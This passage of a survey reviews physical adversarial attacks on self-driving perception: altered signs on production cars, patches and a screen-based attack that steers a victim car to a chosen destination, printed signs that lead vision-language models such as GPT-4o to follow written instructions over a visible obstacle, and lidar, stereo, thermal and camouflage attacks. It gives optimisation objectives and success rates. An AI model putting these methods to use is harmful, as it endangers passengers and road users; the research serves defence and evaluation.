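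The attack did less well in their outdoor test. They fixed a printed SysAdv patch to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera. The patch had no effect between 20 and 12 metres, because the camera did not capture enough of the pattern. It hid the sign in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres and in all frames between 8 and 4 metres. A car at 40 km/h takes about 0.7 seconds to cover the first 8 metres, or 14 frames at 20 frames a second, so under the three-frame rule it would have begun to stop well before the patch started to work. SysAdv is meant to work at the distances where this print failed, so its success in one set-up is weak evidence that it would work with another camera.

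### Four production cars

A simulator cannot show how a carmaker's own software responds to an altered sign. For the study they presented at a February 2025 conference, Wang and colleagues tested four borrowed or rented cars from best-selling brands, all 2023 or 2024 models. They had agreed to keep the manufacturers anonymous, so they listed five models, including one they had not tested: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

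One of the cars could recognize only stop signs, two could recognize only speed limits and one could recognize both, which gave the team five functions to attack. For each function they prepared RP2, SIB and FTE signs, and they computed every attack on two detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, for a total of 30 combinations. They drove past each sign three times and counted a success if the car failed to display the sign when it should have.

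The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, it worked on all three runs. Both were attacks on the stop-sign function of the car that could also read speed limits, one using RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN and the other using SIB computed on YOLO v5. FTE, which had fooled a 2021 production car in its inventors' test, failed on all four.

The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for attacks on unfamiliar detectors. This is the best evidence so far that figures from research models overstate the effect of an altered sign on a production car.

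But an attacker can choose which sign to use, rather than picking at random from the 30 combinations. Someone who rented the vulnerable car and tried all six stop signs on it would have found two that worked every time, and an attacker needs only one. They would have found none that worked on the other three cars. The weakness seems to be specific to particular products, so the average is a poor guide to the risk for any one of them.

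Three runs per sign is also a small sample. An attack that works on half of all passes has a one-in-eight chance of failing all three, so some of the 28 might work occasionally. Wang and colleagues explained that 30 runs per sign would have taken at least ten hours for each car, during which the light would have changed too much.

The team tested in mild conditions, on sunny afternoons on an empty car park roof with a 5 mph speed limit. They looked at the sign on the car's display and did not test whether the car would brake or change speed. They tested only hiding attacks, so the 6.67% does not apply to attacks that create false signs.

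The signs were on the roof only for the test, so no map could have contained them, and the cars cannot have resisted the attacks by using map data.

Wang and colleagues estimated that their results cover at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. This is optimistic, because they counted the sales of all five brands on their list, including the one they had not tested, and assumed that one model could represent its whole brand.

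### Signs that a car remembers

The team discovered spatial memorization while investigating why the success rate was low. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds and then hid the sign. They waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds, then drove past where the sign had been.

Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after a minute in every run, whereas an ordinary tracker typically keeps a missing object for three seconds at most. The fourth car, which could read only stop signs, lost the sign every time. The car that could read both stop signs and speed-limit signs kept displaying the stop sign until it had passed the sign's location. It displayed a speed limit only as it passed the sign, which makes sense because a new limit applies from the sign onwards.

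Suppose a car with such a memory gets m separate chances to read a sign on its approach, and the attack succeeds with probability x at each one. A hiding attack has to succeed every time, and an appearing attack only once. Wang and colleagues called the resulting success rates SysHA and SysAA:

SysHA = xᵐ

SysAA = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, the hiding attack succeeds 0.5⁵ ≈ 3% of the time and the appearing attack succeeds 1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97% of the time. A paper that reported only the share of frames fooled would score both attacks at 50%.

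The number of chances is m = d/(vt), where d is the distance from which the car can read the sign, v is the car's speed and t is the shortest time it must see a sign to memorise it. In practice x also varies with distance, so the full formulas multiply the rates for the different stretches of road. An attack that always works in the far half of the approach and never in the near half has an average success rate of 50%, but it always fails if it is meant to hide a sign and always succeeds if it is meant to make a false one appear.

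The formulas treat the chances as independent, which exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of attack. The print, light and detector stay the same throughout the approach, so an attack that works at one distance is more likely to work at the next. If all five chances always succeeded or failed together, both kinds of attack would succeed 50% of the time. The figures for a real car probably lie between these extremes.

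They also suggest that the slow speed on the car park roof made the attacks less likely to succeed. A car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but only about 3 seconds at 35 mph. If it needs one second to memorise a sign, it has 22 chances at the lower speed and three at the higher one. A hiding attack with a 90% success rate at each chance would then work on 10% of passes at 5 mph and on 73% at 35 mph. Some of the attacks that failed on the roof might do better in traffic.

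Memory cannot fully explain the failures. None of the six altered stop signs fooled the car without memory, and the car that was fooled by two of them has memory. To fool that car at 5 mph, the signs apparently had to go undetected almost continuously for many seconds. Its detector must have been unusually vulnerable to those two patterns, but the researchers could not inspect the software to find out why.

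Wang and colleagues then used the full formulas to recalculate older results for speeds of 25 to 35 mph. They did not know how long a car must see a sign to memorise it, so they averaged over values from 0.05 seconds to one second. Each attack in this table was tested on the detector it was designed for.

| Hiding attack | Average share of frames | With memory (SysHA) |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
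| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP2 falls so far because it hid the sign in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, where a car can easily read it. These results are calculated from frame counts and were not tested on a car.

They also measure something different from the stop-sign simulations. Under SysHA, a hiding attack fails if the car reads the sign at any point before passing it. That test suits a dashboard display, but a car at 30 mph that first reads a stop sign from 8 metres away will display it correctly and still cross the stop line. SIB hid the sign in at least 99% of frames beyond 15 metres and was least effective between 5 and 10 metres, so the 45.1% probably understates its effect on a car that has to brake for the sign by itself.

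### Why false signs are easier

The same recalculation reversed the ranking of SIB's two attacks. On the detector SIB targeted, its hiding attack was about three times as successful as its appearing attack when judged by frames. When memory was included, the appearing attack was more successful, at 87.6% against 45.1%. The gap was wider on detectors that SIB had not targeted, at 64.2% against 12.4%.

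*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* tested false signs on production cars. Its attack, DiffSign, uses an image generator to make pictures that look like logos or street art but that a detector classifies as traffic signs. The researchers drove two cars past these pictures, ten times for each arrangement, and moved away after every pass to clear the cars' memory. In 97% of passes, the cars displayed a nonexistent sign, either a 5 km/h speed limit or a warning about children crossing.

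The large difference from 6.67% fits the prediction, although the attack was newer and the cars may have been different. This test also looked only at the display. It left out false stop signs because one of the cars could not read stop signs. The pictures were also more conspicuous than the idea suggests. Of 121 people who saw examples, only 21% thought they showed a real sign, but only 41% thought such an image was likely to appear in daily life.

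The DiffSign paper tested in a simulator whether a car would stop for a false stop sign. The car stopped in all ten runs with DiffSign and in none with three older attacks, including SIB. The detector recognised DiffSign's sign from 30 metres but SIB's only from about 15, which was too late for the car to respond. An appearing attack may need to fool the detector only once for the false object to enter the car's memory, but it must do so early enough for the car to act.

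A false sign may also have to stay in view to stop a car. *Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which a patterned T-shirt on one pedestrian made a driving system report extra stop signs, but the car did not stop in any of ten runs. When two pedestrians each wore half the pattern and kept pace with the car, it stopped in five.

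## Attacks on end-to-end driving models and on models that read text

SimLingo, the driving system that stopped for the two pedestrians' T-shirts, is a single research model that takes in camera images and outputs a path, with no separate detector, tracker or planner. Such a design has no list of tracked objects to fill in for missed detections, so any correction of a misread image has to come from the network itself or from the software around it.

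### One network from camera to path

An end-to-end model learns to drive from recorded examples, without having to list signs and road users first. Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026) trace the idea in *UniAda* to a three-layer network from the late 1980s and a 2016 network that turned images from one front camera directly into steering commands.

Many later research models plan waypoints instead, which are positions the car should pass through next. A simple controller turns the waypoints into steering and acceleration. The usual choice is a PID controller, which works from the error e, the gap between what the car is doing and what the plan requires:

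command = K₁e + K₂∫e dt + K₃ de/dt

The three terms respond to the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change, and K₁, K₂ and K₃ are fixed weights.

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. In some driving systems, it describes the scene and recommends an action such as braking. A vision-language-action model, such as SimLingo, also produces the waypoints for the vehicle to follow.

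Both designs are now used outside research. Tesla wrote in its early 2024 release notes for Full Self-Driving version 12 that a single end-to-end network had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets. In December 2025, Waymo described a design in which one part combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions, and a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini helps with rare and complicated scenes. Outsiders cannot tell from these summaries exactly when other software can overrule the network.

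End-to-end driving models are neural networks, and they too have adversarial examples. Zhang and colleagues computed one faint pattern for a whole recorded drive and added it to every image. It changed the steering by an average of 29 degrees on one model, 26 on another and 3.5 on a third, about an eightfold difference in severity. The researchers edited the pixels directly, which nobody could do from the roadside, but their results show that switching to an end-to-end design did not remove the weakness.

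### Patches that stopped the car but could not turn it

The CARLA Leaderboard is a public competition for driving agents, which are complete programs that drive a car in the CARLA simulator. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, attacked three of these agents without changing their code. All three use a camera and no lidar. NEAT plans waypoints, Rails outputs driving commands, and TCP does both. The researchers knew each network's weights but assumed no access to the controllers and rules around it.

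They first tried to stop the car with a patch on the road. For an agent that plans waypoints (xᵢ, yᵢ), measured from the car, they looked for the patch that gave the lowest value of

Σ (xᵢ² + yᵢ²)

This sum reaches zero when the agent plans to stay where it is. All three agents stopped and failed to finish the route. But the attack depended on accurate colours. TCP drove past a patch of random noise and a computed patch that wasn't adjusted for how colours would look in the simulator. The researchers also switched off the simulated light falling on the patch, which can't be done for a real print.

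They then tried to steer TCP and NEAT into the oncoming lane on a straight road, or past a right turn. The patches bent the networks' planned paths, but the cars still drove correctly. Both agents have a fixed rule that steers them towards the next GPS point on the route if the waypoints point too far away from it. With the rule switched off, the patch pushed TCP out of its lane. NEAT still made its turn without the rule, probably because of its PID controller.

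The rule kept the car in its lane even when the researchers simulated a perfect attack by replacing the network's planned direction with a constant left turn.

The agents' designers added these rules to catch ordinary mistakes. The rules only check direction, so they don't correct a plan to stand still. Wong and colleagues calculated that the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town, but it may not help elsewhere. They also cite earlier research in which such rules caused errors in normal driving.

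*Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches on newer planners that generate possible paths and score them. It used NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. On one representative drive, the patches mainly produced paths that ran into something ahead, and never paths that left the road or went the wrong way. Across all the drives, a planner called GTRS-Dense lost at most 3.3% of its driving score. The same planner did much worse when the researchers altered the images digitally, so its resistance to patches probably reflects how little a patch can change the image.

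### Diverting a car without crashing it

An attacker might want to choose where a driverless car goes, for example to rob a passenger or steal cargo. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack called JackZebra designed for this purpose. The attacker drives in front of the victim's car with a screen on the back of their vehicle. The screen shows patches that make the victim's driving model steer left, steer right or go straight.

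To make the patches work in varied conditions, the researchers solved

min over δ, max over c of L(δ, c)

where δ is the patch, c is a limited change to the background and to signals such as GPS, and L measures how far the victim's planned path is from the one the attacker wants. Unlike expectation over transformation, this method repeatedly searches for conditions in which the current patch works badly, then improves the patch for those conditions.

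The attacker's rear camera watches how the victim responds. If the victim is a distance l to one side of the attacker's route and its heading is off by an angle θ, the attacker wants a steering correction of

Δφ = −k₁l − k₂θ

and the screen switches to the patch that comes closest to producing it. Lane-keeping systems use similar feedback, but here the attacker applies it to someone else's car.

Sun and colleagues tested the attack in CARLA on SimLingo and a version of TCP. They counted an attack as successful if the victim vehicle came within about 6 metres of the attacker's chosen destination before a time limit.

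| Junctions on the attacker's route | SimLingo diverted | TCP diverted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| 2 | 12 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| 3 | 10 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| All routes | 34 of 39 | 34 of 39 |

Some failures happened because the simulation software crashed. Others happened when traffic lights or other vehicles separated the two cars, or when the road was too narrow. In a separate test on one route, the attack worked fully in 11 of 14 combinations of weather and light. Heavy rain blurred the screen in two of the other three, and a low sun reflected off it in the third.

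The success against TCP is surprising because Wong and colleagues could not steer TCP until they switched off its GPS rule. Sun and colleagues used a different version of TCP and kept an adjustable patch in front of it for the whole journey. They do not mention the rule, so it is unclear whether their version lacked it or the attack overcame it. This matters because comparing the car's direction with its intended route is the most obvious defence against being steered off course.

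The paper's evidence that passengers would not notice the diversion is indirect, because no passengers took part. The diverted car braked hard less often than a car driving the same route normally, and it ran no red lights. At two of five stop signs, it failed to make a full second stop after following the attacker up to the line. Someone who knew the city or looked at a map could see that the car was off its route, as could a taxi company that tracks its vehicles.

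### Pedestrians who act together

In the T-shirt study, Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues hid a computed pattern in a picture of a red camellia, which they chose because its colour and shape resemble those of a stop sign. They also tested the flower without the pattern, and unmarked shirts.

| What the two walking pedestrians wore | Runs in which the car stopped for a stop sign it reported |
|---|---|
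| Flower with the computed pattern | 5 of 10 |
| Plain flower | 3 of 10 |
| Unmarked shirts | 1 of 10 |

The car never stopped when the pedestrians stood still. The researchers think that walking alongside the car kept the picture in view for longer and slowed the car before it reached the junction.

Each row has only ten runs, and the computed pattern may have contributed little. If it made no difference compared with unmarked shirts, a gap at least this large would still appear about 14% of the time. The evidence for a difference from the plain flower is weaker still, and SimLingo reported slightly more stop signs for the plain flower than for the patterned one. The pattern did have a clear effect on YOLO v5, the detector the researchers computed it for. It worked in 33% of images, compared with less than 1% for the plain flower.

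SimLingo also reported a stop sign at this junction about six times per run when no pedestrians were present, even though the researchers had removed the real sign. Pictures that people would also recognize as a stop sign may therefore be enough to fool the model in a place where it already tends to report one.

### What small cars add

Sun and colleagues also tried JackZebra indoors on a small model car. A server ran the driving model TCP and sent the car steering commands over Wi-Fi, while a phone on the attacking car displayed the patches. Without an attack, the victim drove almost straight. In one room, the patch for turning left produced an average steering angle of 20.5 degrees to the left, and the patch for turning right produced 13.1 degrees to the right. In another room, the patch for turning right produced 10 degrees.

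The paper reports a 100% "hijacking compliance rate" for these tests, but this means only that the model car completed the planned sequence of patches. The car had no destination to be diverted from. The tests show that a real camera and screen can carry the signal indoors at short range. All the evidence for diverting a car to a chosen place comes from simulation.

The March 2026 tests in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* used a small robot with a network that turns each image into a point to steer towards. The researchers ran each attack ten times, with 5 seconds of normal driving followed by 8 seconds under attack. Most of the attacks required access to the robot's software. The exception, a projector that put false lane lines on the floor, changed the steering by 0.27 on the robot's control scale, compared with 0.72 when the researchers altered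 the steering commands directly.

The projected lines also worked on hardware because the network was following lines, as it normally does. They left the computer's workload almost unchanged, so a monitor that checks for unusual processing would not detect them. One of the software attacks cut the images processed per second by 68.5%, but only because the robot's own computer was calculating the attack. A printed patch or a projector would not cause that slowdown.

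The robot moved at 1 to 2 metres per second, at most about 4.5 mph, under controlled lighting and with one camera. Above 3 metres per second, its steering was so unstable even without an attack that the effects of the attacks were hard to distinguish. The results provide little evidence about cars at road speed.

### Advertisements that change a model's advice

When a driving model answers in words, the attacker needs a way to measure how close an answer is to the desired one. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, turned both sentences into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, a and b, and searched for a patch that gave a low value of

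1 − a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖)

The value is zero when the two lists point in the same direction. The researchers tried slightly different patches, observed the model's answers and moved towards the patches that worked better, without using the model's internal workings.

An experiment in the CARLA simulator tested three research models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, with adversarial patches on a bus-shelter advertisement near a pedestrian crossing and on a motorway billboard. The models recommended continuing towards a pedestrian or turning right towards a concrete barrier in 73.5% to 76% of images with the patches, and in 4% to 6% without them. These figures count recommendations, not collisions. The unsafe recommendations continued for six to eight sampled images in a row, taken half a second apart, so a tracker that only smooths over brief errors would not have filtered them out.

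The group's other paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), tested each model's patches on the other two and found that they kept 73% to 91% of their effect. By contrast, altered signs designed using research detectors rarely fooled production cars. Fernandez and colleagues suggest that transfer was high partly because the models have similar vision encoders, the components that turn images into numbers. Developers often build on a few public encoders, so different driving models can have the same weakness. However, every test used the same simulated scenes and camera, which makes transfer easier than from a laboratory to an unfamiliar car.

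### Signs that a model obeys

A sign detector recognises a fixed set of signs and ignores other writing. A vision-language model can read almost any text, and it may treat a sentence on a poster as an instruction. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested this with ordinary, readable signs. Their method searches for the sign π that produces the wrong answer y′ in as many images as possible:

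maximise, over signs π, the number of images i for which f(p, Iᵢ + π) = y′

Here f is the model, p is the question the driving system sends to it, and Iᵢ + π is image i with the sign added. A language model generates candidate wordings, and a search then chooses among the best ones and adjusts the sign's appearance. The attacker needs to know the system's question and be able to query the model, but does not need its weights.

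The driving test used the method of DriveLM, a research system in which a model receives six camera views and answers a series of questions before choosing an action. The researchers tested two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model InternVL2.5. In the main scenario, the car was waiting while pedestrians crossed. The table shows how often each model chose the attacker's action on images that the search had not used.

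| Model | Without the sign | With the sign |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2% | 82% |
| InternVL2.5 | 33% | 51% |

The attack had a large effect on GPT-4o. InternVL2.5 often chose the attacker's action even without the sign, so adding the sign raised the rate by only about 18 percentage points, and the results varied widely. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's higher rate to its better ability to read text. If they are right, more capable models will not necessarily be safer from this attack.

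They also tested printed signs with a small robot car that had another robot blocking its way. GPT-4o's answer was to proceed in 4% of cases without a sign, 88% with a sign on the blocking robot and 93% with a sign beside it. The corresponding rates for InternVL2.5 were 17%, 54% and 42%. The researchers scored the models' answers to photographs from the car's camera and did not measure collisions. Their one closed-loop test involved a simulated drone, which landed on an unsafe roof in 92% of runs with a sign and in none without it.

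GPT-4o's explanations identified the other robot and mentioned the risk of a collision, but treated the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe. This failure is unusual because the model's perception was largely correct and its mistake was relying on the sign.

Better image recognition would not correct that mistake. Telling the model to ignore all writing would create new problems, because cars need to read temporary notices and the boards that road workers hold up. The model has to determine whether an instruction comes from someone entitled to give it and whether following it would be safe. A fixed rule could at least stop the car from driving into a detected obstacle, whatever the model's output.

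People can read these signs too, so an odd instruction beside a road may attract attention. The attack also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English, which would make it less obvious to some passers-by.

Both models are old, and Burbano and colleagues did not test models trained for driving. Later work suggests the problem is widespread. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a benchmark in which misleading text reduced the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26%. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) examines text that makes a robot's model reason for too long. In a car, even a correct answer could then come too late, since a car at 30 mph travels more than 13 metres in a second.

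### How closely research agents resemble commercial cars

The newer designs keep the main weakness of the older ones, because a computed pattern can still mislead the network. Models that read text may also follow written instructions. An attacker may find no separate sign detector to fool, but a billboard or the back of another car can now influence the car's path directly. In these studies, simple rules outside the network gave the best protection, so a company that removes such rules when it adopts an end-to-end design may make its cars easier to attack.

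The success rates probably do not apply to commercial cars. Wong and colleagues knew of no deployed vehicle that uses the agents they attacked. Many of these agents are also poor drivers by commercial standards. Of the 27 that Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues considered, only SimLingo both stopped properly at stop signs and drove on when there was none. They suggest that the competition's mild penalty for running a stop sign led the others to give stopping less priority. Commercial systems are trained on far more real driving and usually have several cameras, and Waymo's also have lidar and radar. These differences should make many of the attacks harder, but no study described here measured by how much.

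A test in a full-size car does not settle how much crash risk an attack creates unless the attack is physical and the car acts on the model's output. Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, ran path-planning models in an Audi Q8 on real roads and produced errors of up to about 8 metres at the end of the predicted path. But they altered the numbers that describe the car and its surroundings inside the software, and the predictions never controlled the car. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MetAdv*, present a test platform that they say works with five commercial cars from Tesla, Xiaomi, XPeng and Luxeed, but they report no attack results for any of them.

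## Extra sensors and software defences

Most of the attacks described so far change colour or brightness, which is all an ordinary camera records. Sensors that measure distance, speed or heat can check the camera's output, and software can look for signs of tampering in the images.

### What the other sensors measure

Lidar sends out laser pulses and times the echoes. A pulse that returns after a time t has hit something at a distance

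D = ct/2

where c is the speed of light. An echo from 30 metres away takes 0.2 millionths of a second. Many thousands of pulses build up a cloud of points that shows the shape of the surroundings.

Radar uses radio waves. Its outlines are much coarser, but it works in fog. It also measures speed directly, because an approaching object raises the frequency of the echo. For a typical 77-gigahertz car radar, a closing speed of 30 mph raises the frequency by about 6.9 kilohertz.

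A stereo camera is a pair of cameras side by side. Its software finds the same object in both images and calculates the distance as

Z = fB/d

where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the gap between the cameras and d is the disparity, the number of pixels by which the object shifts from one image to the other. Nearby objects shift more.

Extra sensors mainly protect against errors about obstacles. A sticker barely affects the distances that lidar or radar measures, and an image of a person projected onto the road has no height. If a patterned T-shirt hides a pedestrian from the camera, the lidar still receives reflections from the pedestrian's body. But neither lidar nor radar can detect the number on a speed limit sign, so a map or a memory of earlier detections is more useful against altered signs.

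The benefit of sensor fusion depends on what the car does when its sensors disagree. Suppose the camera and the lidar each give the wrong answer in 10% of cases, independently.

| Rule | Real obstacle missed | False obstacle accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if either sensor reports an obstacle | 1% | 19% |
| Brake only if both sensors report it | 19% | 1% |

The Tesla that braked for a projected person in 2020 relied on the camera alone, as the "either" rule prescribes. Many systems instead merge the data in a neural network that has learned how much weight to give each sensor. That weighting can also help an attacker. The review *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes attacks in which lidar dominates the fused result, so false lidar detections lead to unnecessary braking, acceleration or lane changes.

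### The painted wall

In March 2025, the YouTuber and former NASA engineer Mark Rober published a test in which he drove a camera-based Tesla on Autopilot towards a foam wall that showed a picture of the road ahead. InsideEVs reported that the car drove straight into it. A Lexus test vehicle with Luminar lidar stopped before the wall, according to Popular Science's *Man tests if Tesla on Autopilot will slam through foam wall*. The Lexus also stopped for a mannequin in rain and fog, while the Tesla struggled to detect it.

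The wall was an easy test for lidar, because the picture on it made no difference to how long the pulses took to return.

Tangermann, writing for Futurism, described several objections from Tesla's supporters. Rober had used Autopilot rather than the more advanced Full Self-Driving, and Luminar, which had supplied the Lexus, sells lidar. Autopilot had also switched off before the impact. Sportskeeda (2025) quotes Rober as saying that this happened 17 frames before the car hit the wall, and that his feet were not on the pedals. At 30 frames a second, that would be 0.57 seconds. A car at 40 mph covers about 10 metres in that time but needs 27 metres for a hard stop, so Autopilot should have started braking before it switched off.

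Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, answered the main objection by repeating the test with Full Self-Driving. PetaPixel's *YouTuber Tests Whether Tesla Cybertruck is Fooled by Giant Photo* (2025) reports that his 2022 Model Y did not detect the wall on any attempt and that he had to brake each time. The car had the older HW3 computer and, according to InsideEVs, slightly outdated software. A 2025 Cybertruck with newer hardware and software stopped for the wall in both runs.

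The Cybertruck's success shows that a car can detect such a wall without lidar. The tests don't establish why the two Teslas behaved differently, because the hardware, software and light all differed between them. MotorBiscuit pointed out that the Cybertruck runs took place in the evening, when the daylight colours of the printed wall no longer matched the surroundings.

### False and missing lidar points

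An attacker can aim a laser at a lidar sensor to add points where there is no object. Fusion can catch a crude version of this attack because the camera image shows nothing at that spot. Duke University's *WARNING* explains how researchers there and elsewhere found a way around this check in 2022. A single camera image does not measure distance, so false points in front of or behind a real car, along the same line of sight, are consistent with the image. A few of these points can shift the car's apparent position by several metres.

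Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that its attack misled six perception designs, including three types of camera-lidar fusion, and got past three defences against false lidar points. An April 2026 review, *The Next Frontier in AV Security*, combined false lidar points with infrared light aimed at the camera so that both sensors would detect the same phantom object, but tested this only in simulation.

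Mirrors can deceive lidar without any electronics. Lidar software calculates an object's position as if each pulse travels in a straight line. If a pulse travels a distance a to a mirror and then a distance b to an object, the software places the object at a distance a + b in the original direction, behind the mirror. A mirror at another angle sends the pulses away, so that a real obstacle returns no echo. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) describe both effects in *Seeing is Deceiving*, and in a later version of the study they tested a full-size vehicle running Autoware. According to USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026), small mirrors produced false detections that the software classified as vehicles with 74% confidence, and the errors led to emergency braking.

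That summary gives no results for camera-lidar fusion. A camera might not help much, since it would record the reflected object in the same direction as the lidar does.

A solid object blocks lidar pulses and leaves an empty "shadow" behind it, which detectors learn to associate with objects. Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues, in *Invisible but Detected* (2025), attacked a lidar detector by creating misleading shadows. Their defence, BB-Validator, stopped the attack in every test while keeping detection accuracy high.

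### One object that escapes both sensors

Fusion offers most protection when an attacker can mislead only one sensor. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, challenged that assumption with a 3D-printed object. Changing an object's shape alters both its shading in the camera image and the positions of its lidar points. The researchers searched for a shape S that would minimise

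L(camera image of S, lidar points of S)

where L is low when the fused system fails to detect the object, while keeping S close to the original shape.

The attack worked in more than 90% of cases on fusion software from open-source driving systems. The researchers also printed such objects and recorded them with real cameras and lidar. The vehicle hit the object every time in driving tests, but these were simulated and the software is now more than five years old. The results still show that two sensors can fail together. An attacker has to leave a solid object in the road, which could be dangerous even without the special shape.

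### Stripes that change distance

Repeating patterns cause a different problem for stereo cameras. The software measures disparity by matching each point in one image to the same point in the other, but on evenly spaced stripes, several matches look equally good.

If a stereo camera has an fB of 120, an object 10 metres away has a disparity of 12 pixels. If the software matches a stripe to its neighbour 4 pixels away, the disparity becomes 8 or 16, and the object appears to be 15 or 7.5 metres away. An error of a given number of pixels therefore shifts the object more when it reduces the disparity than when it increases it.

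*Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026) showed in September that an attacker can control this error closely with simple patterns. On a commercial ZED2 camera, the patterns made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. The researchers tested two commercial cameras, two conventional matching algorithms, three neural networks and one model that fuses stereo with lidar.

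*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) describes an attack in which researchers projected a pattern onto the back of a vehicle, making part of it appear too close. In a driving test, half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving system. Making the vehicle appear 20 metres farther away could be worse than causing unnecessary braking, because the following car might brake too late, but the reported driving test did not produce that outcome. Tests at up to 40 km/h took place in the CARLA simulator.

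Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, noted that fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error without an attacker. Damage to a camera can also distort its depth estimates. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) shifted a stereo camera's distance estimates by putting a scratched cover over one lens. Two defences reduced the effect but needed considerable extra processing.

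### Heat against thermal cameras

Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that warm objects give off, so they can detect people in darkness or fog. *The Heat is On* (Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lists Zoox, Nuro and Waymo Via among the companies that have added these cameras to vehicles.

Thermal cameras measure thousands of levels of heat but usually output an image with only 256 shades. A very hot object can use up most of those shades. If the image spreads a 25-degree range evenly over the shades, a pedestrian 10 degrees warmer than the background differs from it by about 100 shades. If a heat source widens the range to 200 degrees, the difference falls to about 13 shades. The cameras have processing meant to prevent this, but the researchers found conditions in which it stopped working.

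They also exploited the camera's regular recalibration. A heat source can leave a mark in later images, even minutes after the source has gone. If the mark is shaped like a person, a detector may report a pedestrian.

The researchers mounted three thermal cameras on a car and drove at 40 km/h. Three detectors analysed the images, and the ranges below cover all three detectors.

| Camera | Images in which the detectors missed a real pedestrian | Images in which they reported a false one |
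|---|---|---|
| InfiRay T2S | 93% to 100% | at least 91.8% |
| FLIR Boson | 100% | at least 55.1% |
| FPV XK-C130 | 43% to 78% | at least 83.6% |

No driving system acted on these detections. In separate tests, two models that fuse thermal and visible-light images lost 45% of their detection accuracy. Neither used lidar or radar, which could still have measured a pedestrian's position. For some stationary tests, the researchers chose a setting on the Boson that imitated a scene with a wide range of temperatures, so those results may not apply to scenes with a narrower range.

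### A film over the sensor

Calipari, Kühr and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich used a transparent film that bends light by a fixed angle to change a sensor's effective direction without moving the sensor. USENIX reports tests of the attack in a laboratory and on an automated research vehicle. The paper won the best paper award at VehicleSec 2026.

A shift of 20 degrees makes an object 20 metres straight ahead appear about 7 metres to one side, roughly two lanes away. The shift barely reduced the object detectors' confidence, so a check based only on low confidence would miss it. It did disrupt camera-based lane detection and the lidar software that tracks the vehicle's own movement. USENIX's summary gives results for these functions separately and none for fused perception.

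If the film covers only one sensor, that sensor's data should clearly conflict with data from the others. Using film to skew several sensors by the same angle might hide the conflict, but the attacker would need physical access to each one. The researchers proposed checking for the film's optical traces and for scenes that make no sense, such as a road that veers to one side while the car drives straight along it.

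### Camouflage for several cameras

Extra cameras provide more views of an object but share the first camera's weaknesses. Many modern systems combine images from cameras around the car into a bird's-eye-view map, a grid of numbers that represents the road from above. They then use the grid to locate vehicles in three dimensions.

In October 2026, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, computed a pattern for a whole car that would make its part of the grid look empty. They created pairs of simulated scenes, one with the car and one without it, and minimised

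average of |B_car − B_empty| over the grid cells near the car

where B_car and B_empty are the values in the two grids. Restricting the average to nearby cells was essential, because the car affected only about 3% of the grid. When the researchers used the whole grid, the attack had almost no effect.

The researchers printed the pattern, covered a full-size Audi with it and photographed the car from a platform with six cameras. The targeted detector missed the car in 49.6% of the cases where it had detected the same car in ordinary paint. Three other detectors had miss rates between 42% and 64%. A pattern designed for single-camera detectors, which the researchers had not adapted to the new task, caused miss rates between 29% and 43%.

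"Lost" includes cars that the detector reported in the wrong place. The researchers required a predicted box to overlap the real one by at least half, measured as the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. A box of the right size would fail if it were more than a third of a car's length too far forward, though a driving system might still brake for the car.

All the models used only cameras, and the tests included neither a tracker nor a vehicle that reacted. Lidar would still receive echoes from the Audi. The attacker would also have to drive or park a car covered in a strange pattern, and anyone inside would share the risk of a crash.

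### Training on attacked images

The most direct software defence is adversarial training, which teaches a network to give the right answer on attacked images. In its general form, it searches for network settings θ that solve

min over θ, average over images of max over δ of J(f_θ(x + δ), y)

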